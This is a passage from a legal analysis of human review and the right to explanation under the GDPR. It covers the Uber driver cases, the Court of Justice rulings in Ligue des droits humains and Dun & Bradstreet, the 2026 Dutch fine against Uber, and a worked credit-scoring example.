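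Uber said its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. A risk team in Kraków then investigated each alert by hand. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber closed an account only if two team members agreed. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that internal protocols required these employees to consider facts and circumstances beyond the software's information.

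In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of its team, which the drivers had not contested, and ruled that the decisions were not solely automated. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. The paper nevertheless calls the case clear-cut, because a whole team had taken the decisions. In the Ola case, decided the same month, the issue of reviewers did not arise for the fines that the drivers successfully challenged, because Ola's computers imposed them directly.

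On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers. Uber again relied on its two-person team. This time the drivers argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention, and the judges wanted evidence of what the team had done.

Much of the evidence before the court weighed against meaningful human involvement. Uber told users in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions when it deactivated people it had identified as fraudulent. Its messages to the three drivers mentioned no specific conduct, and nothing showed that Uber had contacted them or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and had then based its final decision on that conversation. The court concluded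 that Uber had not shown the manual investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

The fourth driver lost. Uber had told this driver which behaviour led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that a personal interview had taken place beforehand. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. BDK Advokati describes the interview, although Mike writes that all four drivers lost their livelihoods without a genuine opportunity to be heard. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) confirms that the court rejected one driver's request.

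The four drivers' cases are useful to compare because Uber used the same kind of software and the same team in each. The protocols existed on paper for all four drivers, but they did not help Uber against three of them. The fourth case was different because there was evidence that someone had dealt with that particular driver.

An interview is imperfect evidence, however. An employee can listen to a driver and then confirm the closure because the software recommended it. Another employee might study the GPS records of forty trips, conclude that the software was wrong to flag half of them, and never telephone anyone. The second employee has reviewed the decision more thoroughly, but under the court's approach Uber might find the first one's work easier to prove. BDK Advokati infers from the judgment that people must have a real opportunity to give their views before the controller decides.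 That goes further than Article 22, which guarantees a hearing as a safeguard when automation is permitted, not as a condition of every human decision.

Mike, citing Metikoš and Ausloos, describes a more demanding standard attributed to the case law. A reviewer must be able to understand the system's output, hear the person concerned and reach a different conclusion. Mike thinks Uber's remote reviewers plainly failed this standard. The judgment supports the narrower conclusion that Uber could not show its reviewers had carried out more than a token review. They may still have been able to disagree with the software.

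The appeal court also took a broader view than the District Court of which automated processes matter. Biber reports that in its three judgments that day, the appeal court treated ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions too.

### Who has to prove it

Another Amsterdam case shows how much can depend on procedure. In a ruling that became public in April 2021, the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The court treated their dismissals as solely automated, but this was a default judgment. Uber had not appeared, so no one presented its account of the risk team. Two rulings made public within a few weeks of each other therefore conflicted on whether Uber's fraud deactivations involved human decisions,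 and each rested on one side's unchallenged account.

Drivers cannot easily challenge a company's description of an office they have never seen. After the March 2021 rulings, Pitane Blue reported that two unions objected to how much of the burden of proof the court had placed on workers.

Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure requires a party to prove the facts on which its claim rests, which would mean that drivers must prove the absence of human involvement. But Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. Zwenneblog (2023) compared these provisions and asked whether the appeal judgment had partly reversed the burden of proof.

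A more modest reading is that the court left the burden of proof with the claimant but expected a defendant that holds all the records to support its denial with more than a general description. In BDK Advokati's account, the court found that Uber had not sufficiently disputed some points and had not sufficiently explained others. On either reading, a company that relies on its reviewers has to produce evidence of their work, or it will probably lose.

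The higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich are stricter with claimants, but the claimants there are suing a credit agency that, like them, may not know what the lender did. Uber employed the reviewers and could have produced their case notes. A lender that makes its own scores and employs its own clerks is in the same position as Uber.

Mike cites a 2025 article by Sarra, who goes further and argues that a decision should count as solely automated unless the controller demonstrates a specific and material human intervention in the individual case. General monitoring of the system would not be enough, and the intervention must be of a kind that would have altered the outcome. Requiring proof in each case gives companies something definite to do, since they can keep a record for each decision. But if the requirement about outcomes means that the reviewer must actually have changed the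 result, no review could count when the software was right. It makes more sense to ask whether the reviewer would have changed the result if the file had given reason to.

### Criteria for disagreeing with a computer

The Court of Justice has examined human review most closely in a case about air travel. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking records to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software looks for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime by comparing the records with police databases and with criteria officials have set in advance. Before the unit passes a match to the police or another authority, a member of its staff must review it individually by non-automated means.

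The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the national law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice. On 21 June 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), but only by interpreting it strictly.

The Court had figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, individual review found the automated match to be incorrect for at least five out of every six people identified. Without that review, the police would have received the names of everyone the software picked out.

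The judges therefore required member states to lay down clear and precise rules to guide the staff who carry out the review. The unit must give its staff objective criteria for checking whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes the directive covers, and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination. If the review yields no reasonable suspicion, staff may not pass the match on. The unit must document its reviews so that others can later check their lawfulness. Authorities that receive a match may not rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that harms the passenger, and if the review and the software disagree, they must give preference to the review.

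Without clear criteria, a reviewer has little basis for disagreeing with the software, even though such criteria might seem to reduce the reviewer's freedom. Suppose an officer sees only that a passenger matches a pattern associated with drug smuggling. The officer cannot tell whether the match is a coincidence, and clearing an actual smuggler would be hard to defend, so passing the match on is safer for the officer's career. If the criteria state that a last-minute cash booking means little when the passenger has a return ticket and a documented family emergency, the officer can clear the passenger and point to the reason. (These criteria are invented because real ones are confidential.) The Court also wanted each unit to develop a uniform practice, so that a passenger's treatment does not depend on which officer is on duty.

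The reviewer must also be able to find out what the software did. The Court held that the directive's requirement of predetermined criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weights of those criteria, without human intervention. Such a system might be so opaque that nobody could tell why it had singled out a passenger, and an individual review would then have little value.

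The Portuguese authority had used similar reasoning about exam monitoring a year earlier. Both decisions suggest that an organisation should be able to show what its reviewers are supposed to check before it shows how often they overrule the computer. Compliance is fairly easy to assess in advance, because an outsider can check whether the criteria exist and read them.

The judgment does not apply directly to a lender, however. The Court was interpreting the passenger-records directive in the light of the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, and that directive requires an individual review of every match, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The case also concerned the surveillance of huge numbers of people who were not suspected of anything, which justified particular strictness. A national judge could apply the Court's requirements in a credit case, but the lender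 could argue that refusing a loan is not law enforcement.

### The fine against Uber in 2026

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest GDPR fine yet, after the €1.2 billion Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

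According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French organisation with a similar name to the Belgian one. The Ligue filed the collective complaint with the French data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads a cross-border investigation, so the Dutch authority took over and worked with the CNIL. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber twice in the same affair, €10 million in December 2023 for not properly informing drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

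The third decision concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged possible fraud, for example because a driver seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to permanent deactivation. In the CNIL's summary, these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, and noted that the company had since ended both infringements.

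Uber disputes important parts of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not close such accounts permanently without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a slightly different position, that Uber "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That wording is compatible with the authority's finding about Uber's past practice, whereas the denial to Reuters contradicts it.

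The company also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because, it says, few drivers were affected. It said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure doesn't show how many people the infringements affected in total, because it covers only one of the years in question and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been far more common. The Dutch authority has not published a total, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

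The size of the fine depends on Uber's turnover as well as on the harm. PPC Land reports that the authority put Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 at about €44.5 billion. The legal maximum was 4 per cent of that, about €1.78 billion, and the fine was 46 per cent of the maximum, or 1.85 per cent of turnover. Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that no court had yet made a final decision. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

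If the fine survives the appeal, it will show that ignoring Article 22 can be very expensive. But it gives little guidance on how much review a company needs, because the authority concluded that there had been no human intervention at all and so had no reviewers whose authority, training or habits it could assess. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", whereas the lender's clerk already looks at every refusal.

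The fine also does not change the Court of Appeal's 2023 ruling on the Kraków team. That case concerned permanent closures for fraud, which Uber's staff had reviewed in some form, so the court had to decide whether the review was merely token. The Dutch authority did not have to decide that question, and its finding on fraud covers only temporary blocks. The two decisions are consistent with each other.

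Dutch tribunals disagree about whether temporary suspensions for suspected fraud are significant. The authority treated them as significant, but the District Court had found in 2021 that they had no lasting impact. Uber can use the 2021 ruling in its appeal, although the Court of Appeal's broader approach in 2023 may weaken it.

In March 2025 the Dutch authority separately published draft guidance, for consultation, on what adequate review would look like. It argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when the case warrants it. The second requirement goes beyond the 2017 guidelines, which ask only whether the reviewer could change the decision, but applying it requires knowing which cases warranted a different result.

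### The factors and the clerk

The table lists the factors raised in these decisions and shows how each applies to the lender's clerk. It includes the Austrian jobseeker case, in which the Verwaltungsgerichtshof asked what advisers would consider besides the computed result. It leaves out the 2026 fine because the Dutch authority found no review to assess. The last column assumes that the lender has given the clerk no written criteria and that the file records only the clerk's confirmation.

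| Factor | Tribunals that relied on it | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Court of Justice, passenger records: the reviewer's result takes precedence. Portuguese authority and Verwaltungsgerichtshof: having the last word is not enough | Can overrule the software |
| Competence | Court of Justice, passenger records: reviewers need objective criteria. Portuguese authority: professors had no guidance on reading the scores | Has no criteria for disagreeing |
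| Information | Amsterdam Court of Appeal: an interview with the driver. Verwaltungsgerichtshof: which other factors advisers weigh | Looks at the score |
| Time | None | Has less than two and a half minutes per file |
| Reasons recorded | Amsterdam Court of Appeal: messages named no specific conduct. Court of Justice, passenger records: units must document reviews | Records a bare confirmation |
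| Actual departures from the output | Amsterdam Court of Appeal, indirectly: no examples or figures of decisions that followed a conversation with the driver | Has overruled the software twice this year |

The clerk's review would very probably fail. The clerk's authority is the only factor in the lender's favour, and two tribunals have held that authority alone is not enough. A court that followed the Amsterdam Court of Appeal would ask the lender for evidence about the particular applicant, and the lender would have only a record of the clerk's click. The score would also remain a problem under SCHUFA, because a clerk who looks only at the score draws strongly on it.

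The two overruled decisions would not help much. If the software is wrong about even 1 per cent of the 44,000 files it marks for refusal each year, it produces 440 wrong refusals, and the clerk catches only about two of them. Two corrections a year would be enough only if the software were wrong about no more than one file in 22,000.

This comparison depends on the error rate, so a departure rate means little on its own. The passenger-records staff rejected at least five out of six matches, but their software was very inaccurate. Someone reviewing a much better system should overrule it much less often. In lending, the error rate is also hard to measure, because applicants who are refused a loan can't show whether they would have repaid it. The lender could get some idea by planting files with an obvious mistake, such as a debt belonging to someone with the same name, and counting how many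 the clerk finds.

None of these tribunals based a ruling on the time spent on review, though it is the factor an outsider notices first. Two and a half minutes might be enough to check whether a debt belongs to the right person, but it is not enough to read three months of bank statements and telephone the applicant. A judge could infer from the pace of work that the clerk cannot have considered all the relevant data, but no decision specifies how fast the work must be to support that inference.

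Suppose the lender reorganises the work. The clerk now handles 40 files a day, with 12 minutes for each. Written criteria set out when steady income or a disputed debt outweighs a low score. The clerk sees the payslips, can phone applicants and writes two sentences of reasons for every refusal. The lender has now addressed every factor in the table except the last, and would have much better evidence in court. But if the clerk still overrules the software in only one file out of 500, these rulings do not settle whether a court would conclude that the software is accurate or that the clerk has learned to justify whatever it recommends.

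## What counts as an explanation of an automated decision

If the clerk's review is only a formality, the lender's refusals are automated decisions, and a refused applicant can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The lender could answer with one sentence, a formula or a hundred pages of technical documentation. For almost seven years after the GDPR took effect, the Court of Justice did not rule on which of these the lender had to send.

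### The dispute over a right to explanation

Scholars first disagreed about whether applicants were entitled to reasons for their own refusals. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no such right, since only recital 71 mentions one and it is not binding. They also argued that Article 15 entitled applicants only to a general description of the system, because it uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which require notices that usually precede any decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell again denied that a legally binding right existed, but proposed a kind of explanation that companies could offer anyway. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied to the original argument the same year. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can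 use it, for example to contest the decision, and that a right to such information should be called a right to explanation. The question was still open in 2022, when *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* stated that there was "no general right to an explanation" under the GDPR.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice settled the question in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused to conclude or extend a contract that would have cost the customer, whom the Court calls CK, €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her insufficiently creditworthy.

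CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court held that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had predicted her behaviour, and that Dun & Bradstreet had breached Article 15(1)(h).

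CK had won, but the judgment did not specify what the company had to disclose. Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city refused because it thought the company had already done enough. She challenged the refusal in the Administrative Court in Vienna, which had to decide what "meaningful information" meant before it could order enforcement.

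That court appointed an expert, who said Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value (ages 31 and 34, for instance, might count the same). The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information against other people's results, in at least 25 comparable cases according to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. There was good reason to check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had received an assessment that she could not be trusted to pay €10 a month.

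The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice in 2022. The Court of Justice suspended the case until the SCHUFA judgment, then asked whether that judgment had made the questions unnecessary. The Vienna court said it had not, because SCHUFA established when people have a right to learn the logic of a score, but not how much detail they should get.

In a non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Richard de la Tour proposed that the explanation should describe the method, the criteria and their weighting. It should also be complete enough for the person affected to verify that it is accurate and that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He did not think companies had to disclose algorithms that only specialists could understand.

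### What the Court required

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies across the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese texts emphasise usefulness, the Romanian text relevance, and the Spanish and Polish texts importance. The English and German words can refer to both the intelligibility and the value of the information. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company cannot choose the least demanding one.

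The Court then considered the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). Article 22(3) gives people the right to express their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Selbst and Powles's approach prevailed on this point, at least for decisions that fall under Article 22.

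The controller must explain, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, "the procedure and principles actually ..." to the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because the Court considered neither concise and intelligible enough. Simply handing over the central item on the Vienna expert's list would therefore not meet the duty. A company also cannot avoid the duty by pointing to the complexity of its system.

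The Court gave only one example of what might be enough. It said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have been accepted with one fewer unpaid bill". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of explanation. The Court was cautious in approving it. It left the finding to the Vienna court and assessed whether the statement would be intelligible, without saying that it would always be complete.

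The Court also required less verification than its Advocate General had proposed. It did not adopt his requirement of a verifiable causal link, and observed that people can check their personal data through the general right of access in Article 15(1). If Dun & Bradstreet had given the operator a different profile from the one it described to CK, it had to explain how it obtained the profile the operator received. But CK would largely have to trust that this second explanation was true. Where the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the material and decide how much of it to disclose.

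Commentators are divided over how much the ruling achieved. *Dun & Bradstreet: A Pyrrhic Victory for the Contestation of AI under the GDPR* argues that it both strengthens and weakens people's ability to assess AI systems for themselves, since it requires understandable explanations but excludes in-depth technical information. According to *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026), the Court left open what counts as meaningful, and technical standards will have to settle this. The criticism is fair for cases the Court did not address. However, companies now know two responses that are insufficient and have one example to follow, and the ruling, unlike the Working Party's guidelines, is binding.

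The example fits some companies better than others. The SAFE Finance Blog points out that CK faced two automated decisions: the calculation of her score and the operator's refusal, which arguably depended on a minimum score. Only the first was before the Court. Dun & Bradstreet could tell CK how many points a different address would have added, but it could not tell her whether those points would have got her the phone contract unless it knew the operator's minimum score.

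### What national authorities have demanded

National courts and regulators had ordered explanations for years before the ruling. They disagreed mainly about whether a company must explain how its system treats people in general or why it reached a particular result for one person.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber's review of three drivers had not been meaningful and ordered the company to explain the automated decisions to close their accounts. Its orders to Ola covered, among other things, the fraud scores and earnings profiles the company kept on drivers. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, drawing on the case-law review by Metikoš and Ausloos, reports that the Amsterdam court required only the aggregate weight of each factor, meaning its importance across all cases. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position.

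Aggregate weights can mislead the person who asked for an explanation. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight in a model overall, but credit history decides one applicant's case. An applicant who receives only the general figure will dispute the role of income instead of credit history. That figure alone would probably not satisfy the Court of Justice now, because the Court referred to the result of the decision as well as the mechanism.

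Claimants have also asked for far more than they were likely to get, including complete source code and exact scoring formulas. Courts in Germany and Austria have generally held that an explanation need not let people recalculate their own score. Górski describes the usual compromise as disclosing the types of data, the main factors, the purpose of the model and the role of automation, but not the source code or exact parameters.

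Some regulators have insisted that companies give reasons for individual decisions. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it refused a credit card to a customer with a good credit record and a regular high income, then answered his questions with general remarks about scoring. Metikoš and Ausloos identify Berlin's authority as the first to require a justification of the decision itself. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected card applications from several creditworthy people and the company did not adequately answer those who asked why.

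Sweden's data protection authority fined the payment company Klarna 7.5 million kronor in March 2022 for shortcomings in its privacy notice, including what it said about automated credit decisions. Klarna had named the types of information it used, but the authority also expected it to indicate which circumstances could be decisive for a refusal. An administrative court reduced the fine to 6 million kronor, and the administrative court of appeal restored the original amount in 2024.

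The Swedish case concerned a notice for all customers, so the authority could not require it to give reasons for individual refusals. The authority still found that a list of data types was not enough. The Berlin and Hamburg fines concerned people who had already been refused and had asked why. A lender that wants to satisfy all three authorities needs both a general notice that identifies the decisive circumstances and an answer specific to the individual case.

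### One refusal, several true explanations

A small scoring formula makes it possible to test these standards. Suppose the lender calculates

Score = 50 + 4 × years at address − 6 × missed payments + 0.005 × monthly income in euros,

and accepts anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant has lived at the same address for one year, has missed two payments and earns €1,800 a month. The score is 50 + 4 − 12 + 9 = 51, so the lender refuses the loan. The table shows what would have happened if some of the data had been different.

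| Change to the applicant's data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | Refused |
| No missed payments | 63 | Accepted |
| Four years at the address | 63 | Accepted |
| Income of €3,600 | 60 | Accepted |
| One missed payment | 57 | Refused |
| One missed payment and two years at the address | 61 | Accepted |
| Income of €3,600, but no full year at the address | 56 | Refused |

The lender might first reply that it used the applicant's address history, payment record and income. This list explains neither the procedure nor the result, and the judgment requires an explanation of both. The applicant could not tell from it whether a long stay at one address helps or hurts. One paragraph in the English text of the judgment gives the reply some support, since it requires only that people can understand "which" of their data the controller used. But SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation*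 (2026) quotes the Court as also requiring that they understand how the data "have been used".

The bare formula is a closer case. The Court rejected the mere communication of a *complex* formula, and this one has only three terms. Many people could follow it, although they would still need the pass mark and the values the lender had entered for them. If the lender added these and explained the result in words, for example that the applicant had scored 51 against a pass mark of 60 and had lost 6 points for each missed payment, the reply would probably satisfy the ruling. It would also give the applicant more information than any single counterfactual. The lender could not do the same with a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

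A statement of any one of the three single changes that lead to acceptance is the kind the Court suggested. All three statements are true and easy to understand, but an applicant who received only one would draw a different conclusion depending on which one it was.

- *No missed payments.* The applicant would check the payment record. If both entries belong to someone with the same name, the decision was wrong and the applicant can say so. If only one is an error, correcting it raises the score to 57, which is still too low.
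- *Four years at the address.* The applicant learns that the lender rewards people for staying put, and may object that this has little to do with repaying a loan or that it disadvantages recent immigrants. An applicant who accepts the criterion can only wait.
- *An income of €3,600.* The applicant would probably conclude that the loan was unaffordable, and may never find out that the address counted at all.

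The lender therefore influences what the applicant will contest by choosing which counterfactual to send. A lender worried about a discrimination claim is safest sending the statement about income, and nothing in the judgment clearly forbids this. Following the advice could also harm the applicant. Someone who doubles their income by taking a job in another city would have zero years at their new address and score 56.

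Another method, the widely used SHAP, takes the gap between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Suppose the lender's customers average five years at the same address, half a missed payment and earnings of €2,500, which gives a score of 79.5. The applicant is 28.5 points below that. The address accounts for 16 of those points, the missed payments for 9 and income for 3.5, so the short stay at the address appears to be the main reason. In the formula, however, only the missed payments take points away, and the year at the address adds four. The lender has to choose whether to compare the applicant with the average customer, a blank form or the pass mark, and the law does not specify which.

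Each explanation follows from the same formula and anyone can check it, so none of them is arbitrary. The lender could avoid most of the problem by sending all three counterfactuals with the points and the pass mark, which would fit on half a page. A court could require this without asking for the algorithm. The phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" arguably supports such a requirement, because an applicant who has been told only about income does not know the principles.

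### Can technical explanations do the job?

Real models are often more complicated than this formula, and researchers in explainable AI have questioned whether the available tools can produce what the ruling requires. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision, including SHAP values and comparisons with similar applicants who received a different result. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts were more inclined to consider an explanation lawful if it helped people exercise their rights. The study rests on nine questionnaires and six interviews, too few to show what lawyers in general think, but if legal experts struggle with these explanations,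 loan applicants probably will too.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European and German law, including data protection and product liability, and asked whether current explanation methods meet them. They found that each area calls for different properties and that the methods do not fully meet the requirements of any area. The methods were weakest on correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model did, and on estimating how confident one can be in the explanation. Correctness bears directly on *Dun & Bradstreet*. Many methods build a simpler model that imitates the original near the applicant's data, and then explain the simpler model. If it imitates the original poorly, the lender sends the applicant a clear explanation of a procedure it never "actually applied".

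In 2026 Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber published a systematic review of research that tries to connect law and explainable AI. According to SmarterArticles, they accept that the Court has established a right to an explanation of the specific decision, but find that most of this research fails to bridge the two fields. This finding about the literature does not prove that no company can comply. The lender with the three-term formula can read the explanation off the formula, so it needs no imitation model. Górski cites research in which banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough. For such banks, the difficulty is deciding how to present the explanation and what to leave out.

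A correct explanation may still not help anyone show that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that counterfactuals and similar methods can reveal errors in how a model treats people like the applicant, but do not give sufficient grounds for overturning the decision about the applicant. They identify three kinds of evidence that would justify overturning it, even by the decision-maker's own standards. One is evidence that the data are incorrect, as when a missed payment belongs to someone else. Another is evidence that the system neglected and that should override its result, for instance that both missed payments fell in a month the applicant spent in intensive care.

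Their remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, where models of similar quality give the same person different results. Suppose another formula, 50 + years at address − 4 × missed payments + 0.01 × income, predicted repayment just as well as the lender's. The applicant would score 61 and get the loan. A refusal that depends on an arbitrary choice between two equally good formulas is hard to defend, but no counterfactual drawn from the lender's formula would reveal that choice.

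Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people already have legal rights to some of this evidence. Article 15 lets the applicant see the data, and where Article 22(3) applies, the applicant can tell a human reviewer about the hospital stay. But it is much harder to find a duty to build a second model and report what it would have decided. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an account of the procedure the company applied, which did not include the alternative formula.

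*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that additional procedural support can make counterfactuals better suited to contesting decisions. In the example, the lender could send the counterfactual about missed payments with a copy of the entries and a form for disputing them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) addresses the danger that people read too much into a counterfactual. In its loan example, an applicant assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, which may be false for a complex model. The paper proposes sending the explanation with a card that would tell her whether she can rely on that assumption. Both proposals would help the applicant use a true explanation, but neither would reveal that an equally good model would have accepted the application.

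### Reasons or causes

Górski objects to the whole technical approach, calling such explanations a "regulatory fiction" because a company can formally comply with its transparency duties while the customer learns nothing useful. He argues that explanation methods arose because developers wanted to find errors in their models. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, and they don't get it from the raw output of these methods or from a bare statement that the lender used AI.

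Górski's alternative borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. A judge has to state the facts, the applicable law and an argument connecting them, but does not have to describe what happened in their brain as they considered the case. A judge who relies on an expert witness must do more than report that the expert has decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should meet the same standard. The bank would have to set out the facts of the application, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of reasoning that the customer and a supervisory authority can follow.

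A justification would help the applicant in the example. Knowing that each missed payment deducts 6 points does not show the applicant why the lender thinks missed payments matter, or why a year at an address should offset two-thirds of a missed payment. A justification would have to defend both judgements, and the applicant could challenge a weak defence.

But a justification can be persuasive without being true. The lender might write that its policy is to refuse people with two missed payments because they often default. The formula would have accepted the same person with an income of €3,600, so there was no such policy. *Dun & Bradstreet*, which Górski does not discuss, guards against this by requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Górski suggests that large language models could draft the justifications, which would increase the risk because they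 can write a plausible defence of almost any refusal. He acknowledges that they may present false information as fact and proposes to constrain them with rules written by experts. Requiring the technical account as well would be a more reliable safeguard, because a regulator could then compare the stated reasons with what the system did.

Mike argues that explainable AI is essential for meeting the transparency duties attached to Article 22, which is nearly the opposite of Górski's conclusion. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different audiences. Lenders need technical tools to find out what their models did, and applicants need someone to explain the findings in plain language. *Dun & Bradstreet* already requires that explanation. It does not require lenders to show that their criteria are good, so only that part of Górski's proposal would change the law.

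### The credit directive and the AI Act

EU legislators have since added two further rights to explanation. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, applies when a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to write the directive into national law, and the national rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Annex III lists these systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, though legislators have postponed the main obligations for the listed systems.

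| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The decision is based solely on automated processing | The credit assessment involves automated processing | The decision is based on the output of a high-risk AI system |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | No separate test | Legal or similarly significant, and in the person's view harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
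| Who must explain | The controller | The lender | The organisation using the system |
| What it must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

The credit directive makes the greatest difference for the lender with the clerk. Under the GDPR, the applicant's right to an explanation depends on whether the clerk's review was meaningful, which may take a lawsuit to establish. The directive requires only that the score was involved, so an applicant for consumer credit can obtain the explanation however diligent the clerk is. The applicant also deals directly with the lender and does not have to show how strongly it relied on a credit agency's score, which the higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have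 required applicants to prove.

The directive is less helpful on what an explanation must contain. Górski notes that "logic", "significance" and "effects" could refer to anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. He treats the GDPR's similar wording as an important guide to interpretation, and on that basis courts could apply *Dun & Bradstreet* to consumer credit almost unchanged. The directive's requirement that the explanation be "clear and comprehensible" also supports this approach. Unlike the GDPR provision, the directive also mentions risks, so a lender might, for example, have to warn applicants that its formula is less reliable for people with short credit histories.

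Article 86 grants a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" even when a person took the final decision. In the clerk's case, the lender would have to disclose that software had marked the file for refusal and that the clerk normally confirms its results. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, regards the right as essential for accountability and redress in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that such rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different for an explanation to connect them. The clerk's case suggests a limit to that criticism, since an applicant who knows nothing about how the software works can still understand and use the fact that nobody read the payslips.

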